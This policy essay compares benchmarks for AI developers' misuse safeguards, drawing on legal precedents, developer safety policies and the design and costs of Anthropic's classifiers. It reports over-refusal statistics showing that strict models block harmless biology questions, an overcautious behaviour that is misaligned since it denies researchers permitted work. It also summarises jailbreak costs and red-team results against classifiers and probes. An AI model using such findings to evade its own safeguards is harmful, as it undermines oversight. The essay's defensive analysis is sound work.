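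A strict safeguard may also block users' legitimate work. Under a typical-practice benchmark, one developer can adopt such a safeguard without the rest of the industry having to match it, so a biologist whose question one model refuses can ask another. An attacker can do the same, which is the main argument for using the leading developer's safeguards as the benchmark.

### Custom in the courts

American courts have long had to decide whether a firm that does what its competitors do has been careful enough. The best-known case is about radios on tugboats. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The captains of three other tugs had taken shelter after hearing the government's twice-daily weather forecasts by radio, but the radios on the Hooper and the Montrose didn't work.

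In *The T.J. Hooper*, 53 F.2d 107 (S.D.N.Y. 1931), trial judge Coxe relied largely on typical practice when he held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radios. A captain testified that 90% of coastal tugs had effective radios, and Coxe found that their use was almost universal.

The appeal judgment, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* (1932), reached the same result for a different reason. Many of the radios belonged to the captains, and only one company equipped its tugs with them, so Judge Learned Hand found no general custom among owners of supplying them. He held the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

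The judges disagreed about the custom because Coxe looked at how many tugs had radios and Hand looked at how many owners supplied them. A regulator could have similar trouble with misuse classifiers if most developers ran one on some product but few ran one on every product.

Hand thought that reasonable care is usually common practice, but he refused to let common practice define it. A later appeals court read the case to mean that judges need a good reason to find that a whole industry has lagged. On that reading, common practice carries considerable weight but is not a complete defence. Hand also wrote that where practice was divided, the firms that thought a device necessary were right and the others too slack. This resembles a leading-developer benchmark, but he had already found the radio cheap and effective, so his reasoning would be harder to apply to a costly or unproven classifier.

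AI developers seem to have lagged together in at least one area. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested how 52 models respond to dangerous and harmless biology questions. In one undisclosed category of dangerous questions, most models answered everything. Even the four models with the best overall refusal rates answered up to 83% of the questions in that category. A benchmark based on either the median or the leader would leave most of this gap open.

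Custom has more weight in medical negligence, where American courts generally let the profession define the standard of care. A famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's highest court held an ophthalmologist liable for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40. Courts and legislatures in several other states reacted unfavourably.

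The usual reason for deferring to doctors is that judges and juries know too little medicine to second-guess them, and they also know too little about AI safeguards. But medical custom comes from many thousands of practitioners who see what happens to their patients, while a handful of companies set the custom in frontier AI. A doctor's mistakes also mainly harm the doctor's own patients, whereas many of the people at risk from a jailbroken model are not its developer's customers. The developer therefore has less commercial reason to adopt the right safeguards.

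Deference to typical practice can also discourage improvement. A doctor who adopts a new device early takes on some risk of malpractice liability, as Greenberg notes in *Medical Malpractice and New Devices*. A typical-practice benchmark for AI should therefore be only a minimum, so that a developer with unusually strong safeguards doesn't have to justify departing from the norm.

### Good practice and the state of the art

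British health and safety law usually requires only good practice, not best practice, which helps the case for the median. But before the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognises a common practice as good, it must be satisfied that the practice takes account of costs, benefits and technical feasibility, and that firms can tell clearly what it involves. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* treats industry practice as only one source of good practice, alongside official guidance and recognised standards.

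HSE's system also offers predictability without relying on a median. Some of the official guidance consists of approved codes, and a firm that follows a code's advice on a specific matter has done enough to comply with the law on that matter. An AI regulator could publish a similar code, perhaps starting with what most developers do and adding what they have neglected.

German law goes further and distinguishes three levels of technical standard. The Federal Constitutional Court described them in 1978, after a farmer sued to stop a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The law on nuclear power required every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. The court ruled that this wording was not too vague, partly because fixed rules would hold back better safety measures.

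The lowest of the three levels of technical standard in German law refers to generally recognised technical rules. According to the translation in the University of Texas School of Law's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), officials then only have to find out what most practising engineers think, but the standard lags behind new technology. The next level, the state of the art, can include measures that are not yet generally recognised or confirmed in practice, which makes it harder for officials and courts to establish the facts. The highest level, the state of science and technology, applied to the Kalkar reactor and requires still more effort to keep up with research. DVGW, the German gas and water industry's technical association, traces this scheme to the Kalkar decision and mentions about forty such phrases in German legislation.

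A typical-practice benchmark resembles the lowest level. A safeguard that only the leading developer runs could already be state of the art, and the highest level might require more than any developer does. The court also held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm becomes more serious. On that reasoning, typical practice might be adequate for preventing a model from helping with petty fraud, but not for preventing it from helping to cause a pandemic.

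### Whether safer models refuse more harmless requests

If the leader's safeguards necessarily block much more legitimate work, that is a good reason not to impose them on everyone. BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offers some of the most detailed evidence on whether they do. Fifteen specialists there wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer for anyone. The team asked each model every question ten times.

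| Model | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (May 2026) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May 2026) | 45.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The strictest models refuse more harmless questions. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of these questions, and only Claude models answered less than 90%. This supports the argument for the median, since requiring every developer to match Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals could spread Anthropic's overblocking to the rest of the industry.

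The share of harmless questions that strict models refuse varies a lot, however. Opus 4.8 refuses almost as many dangerous questions as Sonnet 4.6 and answers at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, it refused 73.5% of the dangerous questions, up 28 points, while its score on harmless questions had changed by no more than about two points. The developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that another model, Beam, refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous questions and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

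SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded" because the wrongly refused questions were mostly close to dangerous subjects. Such refusals are therefore more likely to affect a virologist than a student asking about cell division. BioTIER may also understate how much refusals hinder researchers. Of the 398 questions that a model should refuse, 149 concern research that SecureBio thinks verified scientists should be able to ask about, so refusing them counts as a success even if the person asking is an unverified scientist.

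One way to count both kinds of error equally is to subtract the share of harmless questions a model refuses from the share of dangerous ones it refuses. On BioTIER, this gives Opus 4.7 about 74 points and Grok 4.20 between 75 and 78. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, finds that Grok 4.20 separates the two kinds of request better than Opus 4.7 and refuses about half as often overall. But Opus 4.8 gets at least 81 points on BioTIER, so a Claude model still beats Grok on this measure.

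Benchmarks that cover more subjects give conflicting results on whether there is a general trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests. In Scale AI's published FORTRESS scores for 26 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). *SSP-Bench* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.84. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds almost no relationship across 21 models, and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds none across 72.

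These results can be reconciled. A badly trained model can answer dangerous requests and also refuse harmless ones, and enough such models in a sample will hide a trade-off among the better ones. In the health-attendant test, the more cautious versions within a family of already safe models did tend to refuse more harmless instructions. The results also depend on the choice of questions. Wrongful refusals in SSP-Bench were most common on hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), compared with 3.3% on illegal activities. Figures like these are weak evidence of how much safeguards against weapons reduce a model's usefulness.

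FORTRESS also shows that models with similar risk scores can refuse harmless requests at very different rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 out of 100 and refused 21% of harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4, using extended reasoning, had a risk score of 18 but refused only 5%.

Overblocking is therefore a good objection to requiring every developer's models to refuse as much as the strictest model does. It is a much weaker objection to requiring them to refuse 70% or 80% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, since Gemini and Grok have each reached that range while answering nearly all the harmless ones.

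### An unstable median

A median works best when there are many developers and their results are spread fairly evenly. FAR.AI's jailbreak test covered only four developers, and their results fell into two groups that were far apart. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, and Timm and colleagues put the average above $14,200 for both Claude and GPT. The median of four numbers is halfway between the middle two, which here is at least $7,239. No developer's result is near that figure, so a fifth developer could move the median a long way in either direction.

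| Fifth developer's cost | Median of the five |
|---|---|
| $50 | $278 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Gemini meets the benchmark as it is if the newcomer is weak, but if the newcomer is strong, Google has to make Gemini at least 51 times as expensive to break, even though none of the four existing models has changed. Google couldn't plan for this without knowing who was about to join the industry and how good their safeguards would be, so the median would lose much of its advantage in predictability.

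In a larger industry, one newcomer would usually move the median less. If 101 developers had costs spread evenly from $100 to $10,100, adding one weak developer would lower the median by only $50. The median could still jump if a hundred developers were split exactly in half between weak and strong, but an exact split would be unusual among that many developers, while it can easily happen among four.

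Even a small group can have a steady median when its results are spread out. Between May and July, the BioTIER refusal rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each changed by 12 to 28 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed, yet the median of the four fell only from 73.7% to 70.8%. Random search broke none of the four models in FAR.AI's biology tests, so adding one weak developer would leave the median at the leaders' level. The median becomes unreliable when developers are sharply divided, which is also when people most want a benchmark to bring them together.

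Requiring every developer to match the second-best result would avoid much of this instability. It would require a cost above $14,200 on FAR.AI's overall figures, whether the fifth developer was weak or strong. One company's mistake still couldn't bind the others. In the earlier example of a useless safeguard, the chance that at least two of the five developers adopt it is about 26%, compared with 67% for the leading-developer benchmark and 6% for the median. But if only two companies use a safeguard, that is weaker evidence that an ordinary developer can afford it than if a majority do. The standard could also fall sharply if either of the top two weakened its safeguards.

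## Rules that refer to competitors' safeguards

Some developers' policies already refer to rivals' safeguards. Anthropic promises, in certain circumstances, to catch up with rivals whose safeguards are stronger, while OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The laws and agreements that cover these companies mostly use vaguer terms, such as "best practices" and "state of the art".

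### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments, each tied to a scenario. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Delay if necessary? |
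|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To meet or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes |
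| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at comparable or lower effort or cost | A significant effort to meet or exceed the safeguard's performance | Not necessarily |

The second scenario comes closest to a leading-developer benchmark, but it doesn't apply if even one competitor with a highly capable model has poor safeguards. If three rivals had highly capable models with excellent safeguards and a fourth had one with poor safeguards, Anthropic would not have to match the first three. The first scenario wouldn't apply either, because Anthropic wouldn't be in the lead. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

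If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are risky too, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' in a risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

For today's models, the third scenario probably matters most, since it doesn't depend on a model that can replace Anthropic's researchers. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents shows how it might work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If OpenAI's system were significantly better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to build an equivalent if it could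 do so for the same 20% increase, but the commitment wouldn't apply if the increase would be 60%.

This differs from the British test of reasonable practicability, which compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Anthropic instead compares what the safeguard would cost it with what the competitor paid. A safeguard that costs Anthropic three times as much as it cost OpenAI falls outside the commitment, even if it would prevent ten times its cost in harm. The commitment also doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release, so Anthropic can launch a model with the weaker safeguard as long as it is working on the better one.

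### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements in that area of capability, on three conditions:

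- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

The third condition alone would not require much. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok at an average cost of $58, so a model that cost $100 to break would be more protective than Grok. The first condition is therefore the important one, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The public acknowledgement would at least let others challenge that judgement.

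OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework's three conditions don't apply to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient without OpenAI announcing anything.

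The wording may change soon. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, which it had expected to update before any model reached Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the company's Astra model that rating for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and noted that the company makes its decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If it lacks that knowledge, it would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

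Other developers make different comparisons. Google may consider a rival's weaker safeguards when it judges the risk of misuse. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could bring Meta's own model below the threshold. xAI's 2025 framework allowed for releasing a model with a high risk of some cyber misuse if the model would help defenders more than attackers. This test compares a model's harms with its benefits and doesn't depend on rivals' safeguards.

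### Pauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. A footnote allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but the default was to stop. Anthropic's firm promise to delay is now narrower and applies only if it has a significant lead or if all its relevant competitors are well protected.

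Anthropic gave its reasons for the change in the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had put its current safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but thought stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. Its tests also couldn't clearly establish whether models had passed the danger thresholds, which made it harder to persuade others to act, and governments had moved slowly. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped unilateral pause pledges as well.

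The Tech Trenches newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a promise to slow down only if every rival does the same is "a pledge that never has to be kept". This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's second scenario, since one careless competitor is enough to release the company from its promise. It doesn't apply to the first scenario, which requires Anthropic to act alone when it is far enough ahead.

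Developers have also slowed down without waiting for rivals. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its research environments. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Both delays were also short, so they are weak evidence about what either company would do if safety required it to stop for a year while a rival caught up.

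### Laws and the White House accord

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter defines best practice as what developers of the riskiest models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

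The Code's "state of the art" standard is stricter on paper than a leading-developer benchmark, because the forefront of research can include methods that no company has deployed. But the Code applies the standard mainly to a developer's written safety framework and its model evaluations. Its requirements for safeguards depend mainly on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which each developer judges using criteria it sets in advance. A developer could therefore need state-of-the-art evaluations without needing the industry's best classifier.

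The Code also lets a developer do less testing, and in particular skip independent outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The new model must not create materially different risks or score higher on tests of dangerous capability. The developer must also know a good deal about the reference model, including its architecture and safeguards. This information is easy to get for its own earlier models but very hard to get for a rival's closed model, so a developer usually can't justify a release just by claiming to be as safe as a competitor.

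The Code also exempts a model from its commitment on protecting model weights if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". That phrase seems to fit typical practice better than the leading developer's, since a measure that only one company uses isn't a consensus. The law doesn't require developers to match either the typical developer or the leading one.

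Under SB 53, a developer can't dismiss the danger of its model's answers by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a public source, but only if that source isn't a foundation model.

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which each company promises four layers of controls: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee. None of these layers compares a developer with its competitors. The evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company with weak controls could therefore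 pass if they work as the company intended.

A comparison might come later, because the signatories agreed to meet and establish standards and best practices. For now, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, there is no common auditor or single testing method. Two evaluators could approve companies with very different safeguards without either evaluator making a mistake.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News reports that one of them would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model that lacks the safety and security appropriate to its capabilities. This standard would be absolute, so a rival's conduct would not excuse a company from meeting it.

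### Four developers over three rounds

Rules that refer to competitors can change their own benchmark, because each developer's response becomes part of the next comparison. Suppose four developers stop 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% of harmful requests, and in each round they all adjust to the previous round's results.

| Rule | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95, 95 |
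| Match the median, while stronger developers stay where they are | 95, 80, 70, 70 | 95, 80, 75, 75 | 95, 80, 77.5, 77.5 |
| Match the median, while stronger developers drop to it | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70 |
| Relax to five points above the weakest | 45, 45, 45, 40 | 45, 45, 45, 40 | 45, 45, 45, 40 |

Matching the best produces the highest level of safeguards, but progress then stops unless a developer chooses to go beyond 95%. That level is fairly secure. Before the first round, the original leader could have lowered the standard alone, but once the others have caught up, their safeguards keep it at 95% even if the leader wants to retreat.

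The result of the median rule depends on developers it doesn't bind. If the two strongest developers stay where they are, each improvement by the two weakest raises the median, and the two weakest gradually approach 80%. If the two strongest drop to the legal minimum, everyone ends up at 70%. Reputation and the fear of lawsuits would probably keep some developers above the minimum, so the real result might fall in between.

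The last rule is a crude version of OpenAI's clause without its condition about overall risk. The harm it does depends on how attackers choose a developer. If 100 attackers all use the weakest model, 60 succeed both before and after the other developers relax their safeguards. If 25 go to each developer and stay there, the number of successes rises from about 31 to 56. OpenAI's first condition should therefore prevent the company from relaxing its safeguards unless it has good evidence that most attackers switch to the weakest model.

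The requirement to stay above the rival also prevents a spiral of cuts. If every developer had OpenAI's clause, none could fall below the starting minimum of 40%, because the weakest developer would have no weaker rival to justify a cut. If a rule instead let each developer cut its protection by ten points whenever a rival did so, each cut would justify another, without limit. However, OpenAI's clause doesn't bind a developer that hasn't adopted it. If the weakest developer dropped to 20%, the others in this example could drop to 25%.

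### Why a leader might hold back

Under a leading-developer benchmark, the leader's improvements become compulsory for everyone else. The leader may like this, since it has already paid for the safeguard and its rivals now have to pay for it too. But it may hesitate to improve its safeguards if it would then have to maintain the new level itself. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A factory manager who beats this year's quota may get a higher one next year, so the manager may benefit from producing less than the factory could.

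Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $5 million a year and is equally likely to bring in $8 million or $1 million a year from cautious customers. The developer expects to lose $0.5 million in the first year. If it can drop the safeguard after that year when revenue is low, the second year is worth an expected $1.5 million, which more than covers the first year's expected loss. If the rule forbids dropping the safeguard, the developer expects to lose another $0.5 million every year and has a commercial reason never to try it.

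A regulator could let developers withdraw new safeguards during a trial period and count them towards the benchmark only once the period ends. That would encourage experiments, but it would also delay when rivals had to copy the successful safeguards.

The leader could also deploy a safeguard without disclosing it. Anthropic's third commitment requires strong evidence that a competitor has done better, so a competitor that publishes nothing may never trigger it. Secrecy could also keep a developer's defences out of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer was withholding details for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. A benchmark based on test results is less vulnerable to this, because testers can measure how well a safeguard works without knowing how it was built.

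Amodei thinks leading developers have strong reasons to publicise good practices. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods and competition for staff pushes other companies to adopt them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

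There is some evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own first framework, and that some companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. But FAR.AI's results show that large differences remained in July 2026. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low for a race towards it to justify accelerating AI development.

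A compulsory benchmark could weaken competition on safeguards by shortening the leader's advantage. If rivals must copy a safeguard within weeks, the leader won't stand out to recruits or customers for long. If they have a year, the leader gains more from going first, but attackers can use the rivals' less protected models in the meantime.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has dealt with a similar problem in energy efficiency since 1999. Under its Top Runner programme, the government identifies the most efficient product of each type on the market, such as the most efficient air conditioner, and uses it to set a target for all manufacturers to reach, usually three to ten years later. The target also allows for expected technical progress.

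Air conditioners became about 68% more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the roughly 66% the government had expected. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the programme, but the targets were at least achievable. A manufacturer could still try to delay its best product until after the government had set the target, although it would lose sales in the meantime.

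The programme doesn't always base its targets on the best product. Officials left hybrid cars out when they set early fuel-economy targets, because hybrids were still rare and used unusual technology. An AI regulator could similarly leave out a safeguard that depends on one company's special circumstances, but it would need a clear test for which circumstances count. Otherwise, companies with weaker safeguards would claim that the leader's safeguards are a special case.

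A manufacturer meets a Top Runner target if the average efficiency of its products, weighted by units sold, reaches the target. An efficient appliance can therefore make up for an inefficient one. This makes sense for electricity, where only the total matters, but it would fail for safeguards, because attackers could choose a developer's least protected model. An AI version would have to apply the target to every sufficiently capable model.

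It would also need much shorter deadlines. A regulator could test developers every six months, take the best result in each risk domain and require everyone to reach it six months later. If each round in the four-developer example lasts three months, the laggards would reach 95% in the second round instead of the first. For an extra three months, attackers would have access to a model that stops only 40% of harmful requests, but developers would know exactly what they had to achieve and by when.

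## Whether laggards can copy the leaders' methods

A deadline for matching the leader is reasonable only if the other developers can work out how to meet it. They mostly can for misuse classifiers, because Anthropic has published two long papers about its system. Better weight security is harder to copy, mainly because it takes more time, staff and equipment.

### The parts of a classifier system

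Anthropic's system starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may and may not help with. Under the example rules for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.

Anthropic has a model without refusal training write harmful and harmless questions and answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and a language model adds simulated jailbreaks. Anthropic trains its classifiers on the results. In the 2025 system, one classifier screened users' requests and another screened the model's answers as it wrote them, so the second could stop an answer partway through.

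*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer two-stage system. The first stage is a probe, a tiny detector that reads the main model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The final score combines the results from the probe and the classifier.

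The software also needs people to support it. Outsiders attack the system for prizes (a bug bounty), and some developers have staff who review suspicious accounts.

| Part | What Anthropic or others have published | What remains private | New work for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Anthropic's rules on chemical weapons | Any later changes | Little |
| Synthetic training data | The general procedure | The data and some details of the procedure | Adding new kinds of attack |
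| Screening of requests and answers | The design and the instructions given to the classifiers | The trained classifiers | New thresholds and tests |
| Probe on activations | The formula, training settings and final weighting | The trained probe | Training a new probe |
| Human review | A general description | Staffing and working methods | Little |
| Bug bounty | The scoring method and prizes | Most of the attacks that people submitted | A new round of attacks |

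Every new model needs its own probe, because a probe trained on one model doesn't work on another's activations. But Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their data to train one. They calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Human review is the least documented part of the leaders' methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists manual and automated abuse monitoring among the safeguards that some members' policies mention. It warns that abuse is hard to define without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research, but it gives no staffing figures. If a developer handled 100 million conversations a day and its classifiers flagged 0.05% of them, reviewers would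 have 50,000 to read. At five minutes each, that is a day's work for about 520 people, so most developers would probably review only a sample.

### How the costs fell

Anthropic first tested a prototype that was far too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on its Claude.ai website. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and earning $95,000 in total. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

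Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000) and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier system, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that one system could both withstand such attacks and add only modestly to the computation.

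The 2026 paper comes closer to showing this. It compares four systems, each of which Anthropic tested against human attackers and on real traffic. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
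| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a forty-third as much compute as the second. Anthropic's website summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports roughly 1% added compute for Claude Opus 4. That fits the earlier figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

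Some of the saving came from better small models, which a rival can't get from a paper. Costs fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third systems, and Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three to the updated larger classifier alone. They trained that classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's own small model, so a developer without a good small model would save less.

The drop in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In the newer comparison, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about 32%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

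The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also fairly weak. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it, made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the first system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The paper does establish that Anthropic cut the cost greatly without any sign of weaker protection.

### What a second developer would pay

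A developer that copies the 2026 design avoids the expensive 2025 one. The estimate below assumes that the developer spends $1 billion a year running its models. The number of training examples comes from a later imitation of Anthropic's method, while the hours of attack and the running cost come from Anthropic. The salaries and prices are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
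| Specialist staff | 15 people at $1 million each | $15 million |
| Synthetic data | 1.26 million examples of 2,000 tokens, at $10 per million tokens | $25,000 |
| Outside attackers | 1,736 hours at $200 an hour | $350,000 |
| Running the classifiers | 1% of $1 billion | $10 million |
| Total | | About $25 million |

With the 2025 design, running the classifiers would cost $237 million a year instead of $10 million. Anthropic's decision to publish the cheaper design is therefore worth about $227 million a year to this developer, far more than everything else in the table.

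The 1% figure might be too low for a rival because Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4, an expensive model. If the rival's model cost a fifth as much to run and needed the same classifier, the figure would be about 5%. The rival's classifier might also need to cover cyberattacks, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart.

Google's experience suggests that large savings are possible elsewhere. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when confidence is high and sends only unclear cases to the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

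Google still had to solve problems of its own. Probes trained on short requests worked poorly on long ones, and training them on long requests would have cost more than ten times as much, so Google designed new kinds of probe. Even then, its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the system's responses.

### How methods spread

Google wrote its paper as a case study for other developers and drew on Anthropic's published research. OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design, in which a fast classifier recognises sensitive topics such as biology and passes those conversations to a more careful one. So at least three developers have built related systems, although Google and OpenAI may have developed many of the ideas independently.

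A published method doesn't guarantee equal results. About six months after Google's paper appeared, jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber domain still took few resources. However, Google had tested its probes on a different model, so it isn't clear whether they also protected this one.

Reports from industry bodies spread ideas more widely but in less detail. The Frontier Model Forum found that all its members' safety policies mention monitoring requests and answers, but only some mention specially trained classifiers. The Forum describes each safeguard and its limitations but makes no claim about which combination works best. A laggard could use its report to decide what to investigate, but would need the technical papers to build anything.

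Contractors can carry knowledge between companies too. The authors of the 2025 paper include people from Haize Labs, an outside company, and HackerOne, which organises bug bounties for many clients, ran the prize scheme. FAR.AI and government institutes in Britain and the United States have also attacked versions of Anthropic's system. A rival could hire some of the same firms, though they would have to keep Anthropic's secrets. (FAR.AI's earlier work may have helped Claude in its later comparison of four developers, because Anthropic already had some experience of FAR.AI's attacks.)

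Staff who change jobs bring knowledge of failed designs that papers usually leave out. They can't lawfully take confidential code or data with them, but they can use their general skills and avoid repeating mistakes. However, a laggard with a poor reputation for safety may struggle to recruit safety researchers.

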